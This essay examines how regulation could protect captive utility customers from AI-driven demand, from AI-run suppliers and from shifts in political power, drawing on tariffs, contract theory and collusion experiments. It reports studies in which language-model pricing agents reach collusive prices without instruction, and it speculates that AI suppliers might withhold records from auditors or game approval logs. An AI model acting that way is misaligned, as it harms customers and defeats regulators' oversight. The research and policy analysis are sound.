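Cost-based rates protect households from scarcity where the utility owns old, cheap power plants. A dam costs no more to run when gas becomes expensive, and customers may already have repaid most of the investment. Suppose a dam produces 1,000 gigawatt-hours a year at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, and households use all of it and pay $30 million. Data centres then ask for another 1,000 gigawatt-hours, which new plants can supply at 12 cents. If the utility averages the two costs, everyone pays 7.5 cents, and the households' bill rises to $75 million. If a law reserves the dam's output for households,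 they still pay $30 million and the data centres pay $120 million.

Québec has a reservation like this, though it covers businesses as well as households. By statute, the publicly owned utility Hydro-Québec has up to 165 terawatt-hours a year of "heritage electricity" available for customers in the province, according to IRIU's *Historical data on electricity production and consumption in Quebec*. In 2000 the law set the average price of this electricity at 2.79 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, and the price has risen with inflation since 2014. Electricity beyond the 165 terawatt-hours has to come from newer and usually costlier sources.

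The United States has a version called preference power, in which federal law gives public bodies and co-operatives first call on electricity from federal dams at cost-based rates. The Bonneville Power Administration, which sells power from dams in the Columbia River basin, has had such a rule since 1937. A 1980 law also stops large newcomers from using up the cheap supply. If a factory or data centre adds 10 average megawatts or more within a year, the local utility normally can't buy power for it at the preference rate.

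These reservations are only as secure as the laws behind them, and ending them would bring in a lot of money. Québec would gain $1.65 billion a year for each cent per kilowatt-hour that its heritage price is below what other buyers would pay. Public ownership helps, because the government that gives up this money also answers to the people who benefit. Québec's government has capped residential rate increases at 3 percent a year, as CTV News' *Energy board scales back Hydro-Québec's proposed rate hikes* reports, but a later government could remove the cap.

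Selling the dam would be a less obvious way to lose the protection. A buyer who paid full market value would have paid for the right to charge scarcity prices, and would resist any return to the old ones.

Low rates also give customers less reason to save electricity. The Institut du Québec's *Un éléphant dans le compteur* (2025) argues that higher rates are inevitable and desirable, partly because customers could save a lot in response. A legislature could accept this argument and still protect households by reserving a fixed amount of electricity for each one at the old price and charging the cost of new supply for anything more.

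*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) lists a "human reservation" of restricted property rights and a subsistence income as possible policies. Inflation cannot erode a reservation set in kilowatt-hours. The most useful restriction would probably be a ban on selling it permanently, since a family in debt might otherwise give up its electricity for good.

*Conversation with Noah Smith* contains the reverse proposal, to limit the energy that goes to data centres. This would also protect people who have no old dam nearby, but it would give up whatever the extra computing could have produced, including better ways to generate power.

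### Who pays for new plant

Most utilities don't have enough old plant to reserve, so the commission has to decide how to divide the cost of building more. Suppose a data centre wants 500 gigawatt-hours a year from the example company, which must spend $100 million a year on new plant and lines to serve it. If the commission averages all costs, the rate becomes $428.3 million divided by 3,000 gigawatt-hours, or 14.3 cents a kilowatt-hour. The data centre pays about $71 million and everyone else covers the other $29 million. If the new plant and lines cost only $50 million a year, the rate would be 12.6 cents, and existing customers would pay less than before.

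*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) found no systematic shifting of costs between customer classes in American data, which fits the case where new customers add little cost. But the data cover a period when many grids could add customers without building much new plant, so the finding offers little reassurance about a data centre that needs its own power station.

*Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) explains that the costs at issue come mainly from generation and transmission. Data centres this large do not use the low-voltage wires that serve homes. A commission can separate the costs by giving such customers their own rate class or contract.

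Idaho now requires this under House Bill 911, codified as *New large load and ratepayer protection*. The law applies to any customer that adds 50 megawatts or more within five years under a contract signed since July 2026. The utility must file the contract with the state commission, along with a "no harm" test that assesses the effect on existing customers' rates. The commission has 270 days to decide, and must approve the contract if the utility shows that service to others should stay as reliable as it would have been and that the customer will pay its full cost, including its share of any plant the utility would not have needed "but for" the new load.

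The customer must also provide financial security in case it uses less than promised or leaves. If the data centre in the example closed after the utility built the plant, and none of the $100 million could be saved, the remaining customers would pay 17.1 cents, as they did when fuel doubled. A customer can't avoid the rules by splitting its load among several connections. The commission reviews each contract in every general rate case, but it can change only future charges, so nobody gets back what they overpaid.

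The statute requires the commission to give "reasonable assurance" that new large loads will not raise rates, but it does not require that a utility fail if the test predicts an increase. Another bill from the Idaho Legislature defined "no rate increase" more strictly, covering the rates, charges and total bill of every existing class of customer. Its threshold was 20 megawatts. The Idaho Conservation League's *SB 1368* (2026) describes a third version with a threshold of 30 megawatts. Under the law that passed, a 45-megawatt data centre needs no special contract.

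The "but for" test will cause disputes too. In *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* (2026), Deborah Glosser asks who should pay for reserve capacity, the extra plant a utility keeps in case of breakdowns or unusual demand. If a 100-megawatt data centre requires 115 megawatts of new plant, the extra 15 would probably count as part of the cost of serving it. But if the utility builds 200 megawatts because larger plants are cheaper per megawatt, the rest may later serve households. Idaho's law also can't be applied to a data centre in another state, even if that data centre drives up the price of gas.

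Hydro-Québec's proposed tariff for data centres is more open to dispute, because it is based on what electricity is worth as well as what it costs to supply. In February 2026 the utility proposed charging new data centres above 5 megawatts an average of 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, about twice what other large customers pay, and said the province would then benefit from the full value of its energy. A data centre operator could fairly object that a smelter with the same demand costs no less to serve. The best reply is that the data centre arrived when the cheap power was already in use, but the same would be true of a new smelter. Charging the two different rates is a political choice about which uses of electricity deserve a discount.

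The draft tariff filed with the Régie de l'énergie (2026), Québec's energy regulator, would give existing data centres a reduction until March 2030 and let customers offer to pay more than the standard rate when requesting a connection. This comes close to the open bidding that Korinek worried about, although the highest bid would not be enough to secure a large connection, which the government has to authorise. RRI Canada's *Tightening Oversight of Power Distribution* describes a draft regulation that would set the thresholds by user, site and type of activity. Hydro-Québec expects data centres to need just over 1,000 megawatts by 2035. At that level all year, they would use about 9 terawatt-hours, a twentieth of the heritage pool.

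### Who goes without in a shortage

Grid operators cannot rely on prices to decide who gets electricity when they have only minutes to prevent a collapse, so they follow an order they have set in advance. They usually start with factories that accepted interruptions in return for lower rates, and ask the public to use less. If that isn't enough, they black out neighbourhoods in turn, while trying to spare circuits that serve hospitals and emergency services. Most households have no priority over a data centre that pays for uninterrupted service.

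A legislature can change the order in which customers lose service during a shortage. Since 2025, Texas law has required new loads of 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets operators cut them off in an emergency. For natural gas carried by interstate pipelines, a 1978 federal act already gives first priority to homes, small businesses, schools and hospitals, followed by essential agricultural uses.

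Giving households priority for electricity can backfire if it ignores what they depend on. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, blackouts hit some facilities that supplied gas to power stations, which made the shortage worse. If AI ran a city's waterworks, cutting power to the data centre that runs it could stop the pumps. Operators would need to know which computing served essential supplies, and owners of other computing would have reason to claim that theirs did.

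In the western United States, the holder of the oldest water right usually gets water first. In a dry year, someone who began using a river in 1890 receives a full share before someone who began in 1950 receives anything. A data centre that bought a farm's old water right could therefore come ahead of a growing town. Idaho's constitution gives domestic users preference when a stream cannot supply everyone, but they must compensate the owner of any older right whose water they take, so households still pay for the scarcity.

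South Africa avoids this by setting water aside before it licenses other uses. A 1998 law reserves water for basic human needs, usually calculated as 25 litres per person per day. That covers drinking, cooking and basic washing, but not watering a garden. Idaho has also limited demand directly, with a new law that restricts how much water certain data centres may consume for cooling (LegiScan, *ID H0895*, 2026). Smith thinks data centres use little water because they recycle most of it, so this kind of limit may burden them less than a limit on electricity would.

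### Food

A grid operator can cut off a factory and keep a hospital connected, but outside rationing, nobody sets priorities like this for food. Farmers sell grain to many buyers, who store it, ship it abroad, or turn it into animal feed and fuel. A household has no legal claim to a bushel of maize ahead of an ethanol plant. If a government ordered farmers to sell some of their grain cheaply to families, the farmers would have reason to grow something else, and buyers could resell the cheap grain for a profit.

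Food also has no equivalent of an old dam, because each harvest takes another year's use of land, fuel and fertiliser at that year's prices. A government can at least keep the land in farming, as British Columbia has done since 1973 by restricting other uses of its best farmland. This would prevent someone from building a data centre on a wheat field, but the farmer could still export the wheat.

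Rationing works because the state takes responsibility for supply. During the Second World War, Britain controlled its food imports, fixed prices and gave each person an allowance of foods such as meat, butter and sugar. Households registered with particular shops, so officials knew how much to send to each one. India runs a permanent programme on a similar principle. A 2013 law entitles up to two-thirds of the population to subsidised grain, and most of them are entitled to 5 kilograms a month. The government buys the grain from farmers, so if AI systems drove up the price of land and energy, the entitlement would stay at 5 kilograms but taxpayers would pay more for it.

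## Whether a regulator could check an AI-run supplier

Reserving cheap power or subsidising grain helps people when the cost of supplying them has actually risen. A commission first has to find out whether it has, and the supplier almost always knows more about its costs than the commission does. With an AI-run supplier, that gap in knowledge could be much wider.

### The rent on a hidden cost

Suppose a water company's unit cost is either 8 or 12. The company knows its cost, but the regulator thinks the two are equally likely. If the regulator sets the rate at 12, the company will serve the town in either case, but if its cost is 8 it keeps 4 on every unit as information rent. If the regulator sets the rate at 8, there is no rent, but a company with a cost of 12 loses 4 on every unit and will eventually stop supplying.

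If a supplier's cost is equally likely to be 8 or 12, a buyer of office chairs could offer 8 and accept an even chance of getting none. A town can't risk going without water, so it pays 12, which may be 50% more than necessary. Asking the company its cost won't help, since it would answer 12 even if its cost were 8.

The economists David Baron and Roger Myerson showed in 1982 that a regulator can reduce the rent by letting the company choose from a menu of contracts. In their model the regulator never observes the cost. Suppose the town would like 100 units, and the regulator offers 960 for 80 units or 1,120 for 100. If the cost is 12, the company takes the smaller contract and breaks even. If the cost is 8, it makes 320 on either contract, so a few pennies more will persuade it to take the larger one. The rent falls from 400 to 320. Shrinking the smaller contract would reduce the rent further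 but leave households with even less water when the cost is high, so this kind of menu is poorly suited to a necessity.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published a more useful version in 1986. In their model, the regulator can audit the company's costs but can't tell whether high costs come from difficult conditions or lazy management. The company chooses between a fixed price, under which it keeps whatever it saves, and a sharing contract, under which it keeps half of any saving and customers cover half of any overrun. A company with a cost of 8 would keep only half of its advantage of 4 under the sharing contract, so it will accept a fixed price of 10. A company with a cost of 12 takes the sharing contract. Its managers then have less reason to look for savings, so suppose its cost rises to 13.

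The table compares this menu with two extremes. If the regulator reimburses a high-cost company for everything it spends, a low-cost company gains nothing by pretending to have high costs and will accept 8. But the high-cost company stops controlling its spending, and its cost rises to 16 in this example.

| Share of savings a high-cost company keeps | Price if cost is low | Price if cost is high | Average price |
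|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 12 | 12.0 |
| Half | 10 | 13 | 11.5 |
| None | 8 | 16 | 12.0 |

Equal sharing gives the lowest average price, but a low-cost company still keeps 2 on every unit. The regulator could remove that rent only by accepting more waste when the cost is high. Ofgem offered Britain's electricity distributors a menu of this kind in 2004 and dropped the method for the second round of its RIIO controls.

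### When the supplier knows far more

The company in the example already knows its cost exactly, so a more capable company couldn't know it any better. The company's advantage depends on the range of costs the regulator can't rule out. If AI might have cut the cost to 2 but 12 is still possible, a rate of 12 could leave the company with a profit of 10 a unit. Equal sharing would leave it with 5.

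It would be worse if the regulator didn't realise how low the cost could go. Suppose it still believed that the minimum was 8 and offered a fixed price of 10. A company with a cost of 2 would accept and keep 8 a unit as profit. A menu works only when the regulator knows roughly what the possible costs are, and a commission that didn't understand the technology wouldn't know this.

Legislators can narrow the range by forcing companies to disclose more. A 2026 Virginia law made Dominion Energy report how much of its grid it uses. The Vanguard USA's *Dominion puts Virginia grid utilization at 41% in filing* (2026) reports that the company used 41 percent of its local network over a year and about 80 percent at local peaks. Dominion said the lower figure didn't mean it had that much room for new customers, and asked regulators to watch the data for three to five years before adopting binding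 measures. Deploy Action, a group that had worked on the law, objected that companies were deciding on new poles and wires now. Disclosure helped by giving the public figures it hadn't had before, but the company still had the advantage in explaining them.

Laffont and Tirole's menu also depends on audits, and an AI-run supplier might control what the auditors could find. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) suggests that AI agents might influence their own memories, for example by choosing not to record new data. A commission can order a supplier to hand over its records, but it can't obtain a study of a cheaper way to run the pumps if the system never saved one. The commission would do better to collect readings directly from the pumps and meters and estimate the cost itself.

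Menus also assume that a company will choose the most profitable contract. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers can't fully specify what they want an AI system to do, much as the parties to a contract can't foresee everything, so nobody can be sure what the system is optimising. A supplier whose system favoured expanding the network over making a profit might take the sharing contract even if its costs were low, and the regulator would then mistake it for a high-cost company.

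### What regulators asked in 2026

American regulators have begun to ask utilities what AI they use. On 24 March 2026, Arizona commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opened an inquiry covering electricity, gas and larger water companies. According to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026), she asked them to describe how they use AI in operations, including forecasting, storm response and buying equipment, and promised a workshop before the end of the year. Her announcement was mostly optimistic about what AI could do for customers.

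New York's commission went further on 17 September by ordering utilities to report on their AI every six months. The order covers gas, water and electricity (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). Utilities had 60 days to file the first reports, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. They already use AI to inspect equipment, model power cuts and deal with customers. Officials worried about privacy, invented information and badly configured systems, and plan to use the reports to decide what rules they need.

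In Connecticut, the attorney general and the state's consumer advocate asked for a similar review on 13 October. They want utilities to report every AI system, its purpose and how closely people supervise it. Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe* lists the areas they want the regulator to cover, including storm response, demand forecasts, equipment purchases, maintenance, smart meters and outside vendors. The two officials cited California wildfires that were ten times bigger than a utility's AI had forecast.

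All three inquiries concern tools that human-run companies use, rather than a supplier whose prices and investments an AI system decides. The Connecticut list doesn't mention preparing rate cases or bidding in wholesale markets, where a system with a better understanding of costs than the regulator could profit most from it. But forecasts and purchases also affect rates, and a commission with a complete inventory would at least know which systems to ask about in the next rate case.

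*Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026), published on the engineering website EEPower, recommends that such a commission require any action that changes the state of the grid to trace back to a human decision or a procedure that a human approved, with a complete log that nobody can alter. This is a sensible safety rule, but an AI-run supplier could satisfy it too easily if one person approved a very broad procedure and the system did everything else.

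EEPower also argues that regulators need to know what a system does, what it may decide and how well it has performed, but not how its developer built it. That may be enough to investigate a blackout. A commission judging a cost would also want to know which cheaper options the system had rejected.

The article also argues that the usual bias in rate regulation towards owning equipment gives utilities a reason to buy their own computers for AI even when renting would serve customers better. EEPower proposes letting utilities earn a return on the cost of installing a system, whether they own or rent it, and treating retraining and monitoring as yearly expenses. This would remove the bias, but it would also give utilities a reason to describe routine retraining as a new installation.

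### AI on the customers' side

AI can also help the people who check utilities. PJ Wilson, who runs a solar and storage association in Puerto Rico, had little time to decide whether to intervene in a case about the island's long-term electricity plan, which had 173 filings. He told pv magazine USA, in *For solar advocacy work, it's "AI or die"*, that Claude Cowork, an AI tool made by Anthropic, went through them in minutes and summarised the parts that affected his members. Wilson had it cite a document and page for every statement, and the ones he checked were accurate. The summary revealed an outdated projection of solar capacity. The tool then drafted the association's motion to intervene, which a lawyer reviewed.

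Wilson thinks AI could help challenge a utility's modelling too. It can estimate how changing one or two of the utility's assumptions would affect the result, which gives an intervenor grounds to ask for a new model run. Small groups that can't afford experts could benefit a lot.

This is one advocate's account of his own work. Checking citations can catch a false statement, but not an important filing that the tool left out. Utilities can use the same tools to write longer filings, and Wilson assumes that his opponents already use them. The larger limitation is that the tool could read only what the utility had filed, so it makes burying a fact in 173 documents less useful to the utility but doesn't help if the utility leaves the fact out.

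Some of the best evidence is confidential. On 30 July, the Kansas utility Evergy asked the state commission to bar people from putting confidential case material into open AI tools, while still allowing secure, closed ones. Evergy argued that an AI company might keep the information or that its system might learn from it, according to HPPR's *Evergy urges Kansas regulators to be cautious about AI revealing confidential information*.

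Evergy has a reasonable case. The material can include details about customers and infrastructure, and a business professor quoted by HPPR warned that AI companies might later compete with the firms whose information they had seen. But a large utility can pay for a closed system more easily than a tenants' group. A fair rule would give every intervenor access to an approved system or let them run an open-source model on their own computers.

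The commission bars its staff from putting confidential information into any AI platform. Its director of utilities, Justin Grady, told HPPR that AI was good at finding a passage in a 5,000-page regulation, but that he had learned no more from demonstrations of AI reviewing utility filings than from his experienced staff. He said he would be "shocked" if the commission weren't using a closed AI system within five years. Using AI to help staff look for mistakes is quite different from letting it decide the case.

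### Sellers that stop competing

A commission can learn a lot about one company's costs from its rivals, either by comparing their accounts, as in yardstick competition, or by inviting them to bid. Both methods are useful only if the companies make their decisions independently. Companies that ran the same AI model might all exaggerate their costs in the same way without communicating.

In an experiment published in 2020, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues tested whether this happens with prices. The sellers were programs that set prices using Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. The programs were not told to collude and could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than competitive prices. When one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while and then returned to the high price. Training these programs was slow and costly, so many economists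 doubted that firms would use them.

Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each copy saw the recent prices and its own sales and profit. The researchers told each copy to maximise long-run profit but did not suggest cooperating with the other firm. They tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Under one set, the firms earned nearly as much as a monopolist that owned them both. The researchers report the same pattern with the newer GPT-5.2.

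To find out why, the researchers rewound the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent continue, after which it set much higher prices. A commission could use the same method to test what caused a supplier's price increase if it had required the supplier to preserve its system.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether high prices last when the sellers differ. Its agents used DeepSeek-R1, an open-source model. Some had instructions to plan for the long run, and others to care only about immediate profit.

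| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results are encouraging for a regulator that can require five sellers with different systems. But Lee (2026, *Who Leads and Who Collects*) found high prices with four sellers and no reliable benefit from mixing models. Lee ran markets of four firms for 200 rounds each, 20 times for every combination tested, using the cheapest models from four developers. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Four copies of Claude captured 79 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would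 bring, four copies of Gemini 72 percent, and four of DeepSeek 24 percent. Four copies of GPT captured none, but only because they raised prices so far that they lost too many customers.

Taken together, Lee's mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. Only the market where all four firms used different models was less collusive than the average single-model market. A rule that required more than one developer would therefore do little to protect captive customers. A regulator would have to test the combination of systems in its market and retest it whenever a supplier changed models.

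An AI agent's pricing can depend as much on the information it receives as on its model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied two firms selling identical goods, a market in which ordinary learning programs usually drive the price down close to cost. Language-model agents that saw a full history of both firms' prices kept prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results, and revised their prices less often, moved towards the competitive price. The paper concludes that auditors can't judge these systems from the model and its instructions alone.

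The operator of a wholesale electricity market could use this finding by waiting longer to publish each generator's bids. The wait would delay outside researchers and consumer advocates, who use those bids to look for abuse. To avoid delaying all scrutiny, the operator could give the bids to the regulator's own analysts at once.

### Electricity bidding

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) simulated four generators on a grid with seven connection points, using learning programs rather than language models. The programs trained for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 settings, which varied in demand, costs and whether the power lines could become congested. Markups were generally modest when the lines had ample spare capacity and much higher when they didn't.

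As with human traders, high prices could mean that the generators had learned to cooperate or that congestion had left buyers with no choice. To tell the difference, the researchers chose three suspicious cases and forced one generator to pursue its immediate profit. In two cases, its rivals cut their bids, which made the move less profitable, and later raised them again, as a cartel would to discipline a member. In the third, the rivals barely reacted, so the researchers attributed the high prices to the grid.

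They then repeated the test with programs that had almost no memory and gave little weight to the future. The punishment disappeared, but bids often stayed high, so congestion must have been part of the explanation even in the two suspicious cases. A regulator that saw only the price couldn't have known whether to investigate the bidders or build another line.

All these markets are much simpler than real ones, and demand in the electricity simulation never changed. Lee describes some evidence from real markets in a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins in local two-station markets rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Unlike motorists, who can drive to another town for petrol, households can't choose which generators supply the grid.

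### Why antitrust law needs an agreement

The managers of four power companies could go to prison for meeting to fix a price, but the companies would probably break no American antitrust law if their AI systems arrived at the same price by tracking one another's prices. The Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a plaintiff has to prove that the companies agreed, not just that they matched one another's prices.

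The legal scholar Donald Turner gave the classic defence of this rule in 1962. He argued that a seller with few rivals can't help thinking about how they will respond to a price cut. A judge who made that illegal would have to either order the seller to ignore something every sensible seller considers or set its price as a rate commission would.

The rule worked fairly well when sellers usually had to talk to keep prices high, because conversations leave witnesses and emails. It works less well for systems that can keep prices high without communicating. Companies can still face legal action over a shared software supplier. The U.S. Department of Justice's case against RealPage, which sells software for setting apartment rents, targeted the sharing of information among competitors, as Keppo and colleagues explain. Power companies might face a similar case if they knowingly gave their confidential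 costs to one AI developer so that its system could set all their bids. Companies that each bought the same publicly available model would be much harder to accuse.

Prosecutors might also ask a company to explain its pricing system. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior official at the department, as saying "'The model did it' is not compliance". But a company that fully explained its system and showed that it had never agreed with anyone could still charge the high price.

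Congress could drop the requirement of an agreement and penalise whichever firm led prices upwards. Lee's results suggest such a rule would often miss the firm that gained most. In his mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the high price, while DeepSeek charged slightly less and took a larger share of the profit.

A utility regulator has a simpler remedy because it doesn't have to prove that anyone agreed. It can cap the bids of every generator in a congested area, as FERC did across the western states after traders exploited California's market. To set the cap, it needs to know what the power costs to generate, and most of that information would come from the generators.

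## Whether the protection would last if captive customers were a minority

Even a regulator with perfect information can control an AI-run supplier's prices only while it has a legal mandate to do so. Until now most voters have been captive customers, since nearly every household depends on one company's wires and mains. Captive customers could become a minority of voters if legislators gave votes to digital minds, because a developer can copy a program far faster than people can raise children. Even if people kept all the votes, they could lose influence if the state no longer needed their work or taxes.

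### Would digital minds keep the law they inherited?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should care more about whether future robots obey the law than whether those robots share human values. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* reproduces a passage in which he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she mainly needs a country where her savings are safe. Hanson expects people to be comfortable among the robots if the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves". A digital mind that owned a factory would want courts that protect owners, and might fear that a government that seized people's savings would seize the factory next.

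*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from a more hostile relationship, in which AI systems pursue goals that people don't want and each side has reason to attack the other. It proposes giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, for the sake of human safety and not AI welfare. In Goldstein's (2024) summary, many small trades over a long period would be worth far more to both sides than a war.

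The size of those gains matters. Suppose a group of AI systems could either seize 100 from people once or trade with them for a gain of 10 a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, trading forever is worth 200, which is more than they would get from seizure. If people's work loses value and the gain falls to 2 a year, trade is worth only 40. Hanson's argument is stronger in that case, because it doesn't require people to have anything to sell. But it does require digital owners to see a seizure from people as a threat to themselves, and majorities have often not seen it that way. For example, American courts protected settlers' titles to land while governments took land from Native Americans.

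Both arguments are about property and contracts, but a captive customer also needs other rules. Only some of those rules would be useful to digital minds.

| Rule | Would digital minds need it among themselves? |
|---|---|
| Price control on electricity wires | Yes, because a data centre also depends on one grid |
| A right to connect to the grid | Yes |
| Price control on drinking water | Only for cooling |
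| A ban on disconnecting homes in winter | No |
| Cheap electricity reserved for households | No, and it would raise their own costs |

Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect that rules only people need will weaken. They argue that states have served their people because they depended on them for taxes, work, and soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. Governments paid for schools partly because they needed educated workers. States funded by oil have been able to listen to their people less. A state funded by taxes on AI profits and policed by machines could do the same. It might still hold elections, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass and how to write them.

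Kuwait, whose income comes mainly from oil, complicates this. Its citizens are only about a third of the population, yet since 1966 they have paid 2 fils, less than one American cent, for a kilowatt-hour at home. When parliament voted in 2016 to raise electricity prices, it exempted citizens' houses, and most of the foreigners who rent flats had no vote. A minority can evidently keep very cheap electricity without funding the state if it controls the state. But the state also depended on Kuwaitis to staff the government and the army, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of dependence.

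Hanson's argument is therefore better for the rules at the top of the table, and the argument from dependence for those at the bottom. A household could pay a fair price for the wires and still lose its protection from disconnection.

### A constitutional floor and a statutory ceiling

In American law, the supplier's protection is also harder to repeal than the customer's, because the supplier's right to a fair return under *Smyth* and *Hope* is constitutional, while the customer's right to a reasonable rate is mostly statutory.

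If a legislature cut the example electricity company's rate from its full cost of 13.1 cents per kilowatt-hour to 8 cents, the company could sue and would probably win. If the legislature instead repealed rate regulation and the company charged 26 cents, its customers would have no similar claim, because the Constitution restrains governments, not private sellers. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this principle to the case of a Pennsylvania woman whose electricity company had cut off her service without the notice and hearing she said the Constitution required. It ruled that the company's decision was not the state's, even though the state regulated the company heavily.

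In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water v. Craft* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a city-owned utility had to give customers notice and a chance to dispute a bill before disconnecting them. But it based this on a Tennessee rule that a utility could end service only for good cause. Customers would lose the constitutional protection if Tennessee dropped the rule.

A majority in a state legislature, usually with the governor's signature, can repeal a rate statute that protects customers. The owners' protection is in the federal Constitution, and amending that takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 of the 50 states. Thirteen states could therefore preserve the owners' protection even after majorities in every state had abandoned protection for customers.

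The traditional defence of this difference is that investors can't move their pipes and customers can outvote them. That argument is good while customers are the majority. If digital minds owned the utilities and also cast most of the votes, it would favour a constitutional right for customers. A few states already give customers part of this protection. Arizona's constitution requires its commission to set just and reasonable rates, so the legislature can't remove that duty unless a majority of voters approves.

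### Elected and appointed commissioners

If votes protect customers, people in states that elect utility commissioners should pay less than people in states where the governor appoints them. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, explain why this might happen. A voter choosing a governor has one vote to cover schools, taxes, crime and electricity, and few people base it on electricity. If promising a tough commissioner would win a candidate 5,000 votes but lose him 8,000 because the utility's shareholders would pay for advertisements against him, he won't promise one. When voters elect the commissioner separately, electricity is the only issue, so the tough candidate has the advantage.

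Besley and Coate tested this on 40 states that kept the same method of selection from 1960 to 1997. According to Besley, households in states with elected regulators paid about $60 a year less at 1992 prices, somewhat under a tenth of a typical bill, after allowing for costs and population. A later test on 49 states also found that elected regulators set lower rates and were less likely to pass on changes in cost. Another comparison found no significant difference, perhaps because voters assume they don't need to keep monitoring a commissioner they elected.

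On balance, the evidence favours a modest effect. But states that elect commissioners may differ in other ways, and a low rate isn't always good for customers. Some research suggests that appointed regulators leave companies with higher profits, and so more reason to invest. An elected commissioner might win votes by keeping prices low this year but leave a worse network to his successor.

The argument about separate elections can reverse when captive customers are a minority. Suppose people cast 20 percent of the votes and digital minds cast the rest. In an election only about utility rates, a candidate could win easily by promising to move costs from data centres to homes. People might do better under a commission appointed by the governor. If the race for governor were close, they could offer to vote for a candidate who protected them on rates, whatever that candidate's position on other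 issues.

### Georgia and Alabama

Georgia voters recently showed that they can remove commissioners who approve rate increases. The state's Republican commission had approved six in three years, adding $43 a month to the average household's bill. In November 2025, two Democrats beat Republican incumbents with nearly 63 percent of the vote, though turnout was only 30 percent of that in the previous year's presidential election (Amy, 2025, *Democrats win big over GOP incumbents*). Republicans called the result a fluke of an unusual election that coincided with city races.

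According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (2026), Democrats won two more races a year later and took control of the five-member commission, although pro-industry groups had spent more than $3 million supporting one of the losing Republicans. Georgia Power had already frozen its basic rates and then lowered bills over the summer. The threat of an angry electorate was probably one of its reasons.

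The voters got less control over what Georgia Power would build. In December 2025, before the first two winners took their seats, the outgoing commission unanimously let the company add 10 gigawatts of supply, most of it from gas. Grist's *Georgia’s PSC elections have become a referendum on energy prices* reports that the new members later voted to reopen the decision and lost to the three remaining Republicans. Customers may be paying for those plants for decades. The commission isn't due to review Georgia Power's rates again until 2028, and an expert quoted in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Democrats win Georgia utility board seats after data center backlash* expects some effects to take years.

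In Alabama, the legislature changed the commission before voters could. Lagniappe's *PSC debate derailed to grill energy advocate* describes a bill that would have ended elections for commissioners and let the governor and others choose them. A columnist in Lagniappe's *Sunday Brunch* says the bill failed after a public backlash. Legislators then passed a law that expands the commission from three members to seven. Broadband Breakfast's *Alabama Governor Signs Measure Freezing Power Rates* (2026) reports that the law freezes electricity rates through 2029 and makes utility officials testify under oath, but that lawmakers removed a requirement for regular rate hearings. Alabama has not held a formal rate hearing since 1982.

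Both incumbents on the ballot lost their seats in 2026, one of them to Jim Zeigler, a Republican who opposes data centres, according to Hedgepeth (2026) in *Alabama’s Self-Proclaimed ‘AI Watchman’ Unseats Incumbent Public Service Commissioner*. Zeigler and another new Republican won in November, according to Gomes (2026) in *AL ratepayers feel energy costs as national groups claim midterm wins*. But voters chose only these two of the seven commissioners who will sit from January 2027, and the governor appointed the other five. The appointees may turn out to be strict, and the law required her to take two of the four newest from the minority party's nominations, according to the Alabama Governor's Office's *Governor Ivey Announces Public Service Commission Appointments*.

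Georgia also shows how the design of an election can keep a minority from winning seats even when its members vote. Each of the five public service commissioners represents a district but is elected by the whole state. Black voters sued, arguing that the white majority could outvote them for every seat. A trial judge agreed in 2022, and an appeals court reversed the ruling the next year. Rocha (2026), in *Georgia Public Service Commission race will be settled by June runoff*, mentions that the case delayed the 2022 election. If captive customers were 30 percent of a state's voters, they might win none of five seats in statewide elections, but one or two in district elections if they lived close together.

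### Customers outside the city limits

Many American cities own their water or electricity system and also serve people outside the city. Those people can't vote for the council that sets their rates, and in most states the utility commission doesn't regulate municipal utilities.

Customers outside a city's limits often pay more for its water. Florida has long let cities add 25 percent to their rates without a special hearing, and charge them up to 50 percent more in total after one. Many towns in North Carolina charge outsiders about double. Some of the difference is fair, since homes outside the city can be farther apart and the city's taxpayers bear the risk if the system loses money. But a flat surcharge doesn't depend on what each customer costs to serve, and a council that raises it can hold down its own voters' bills.

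In *Holt Civic Club v. City of Tuscaloosa* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a city could limit the vote to its own residents, even though its decisions affected people outside its borders. People in an unincorporated community in Alabama had objected that the city policed and licensed them but didn't let them vote in its elections.
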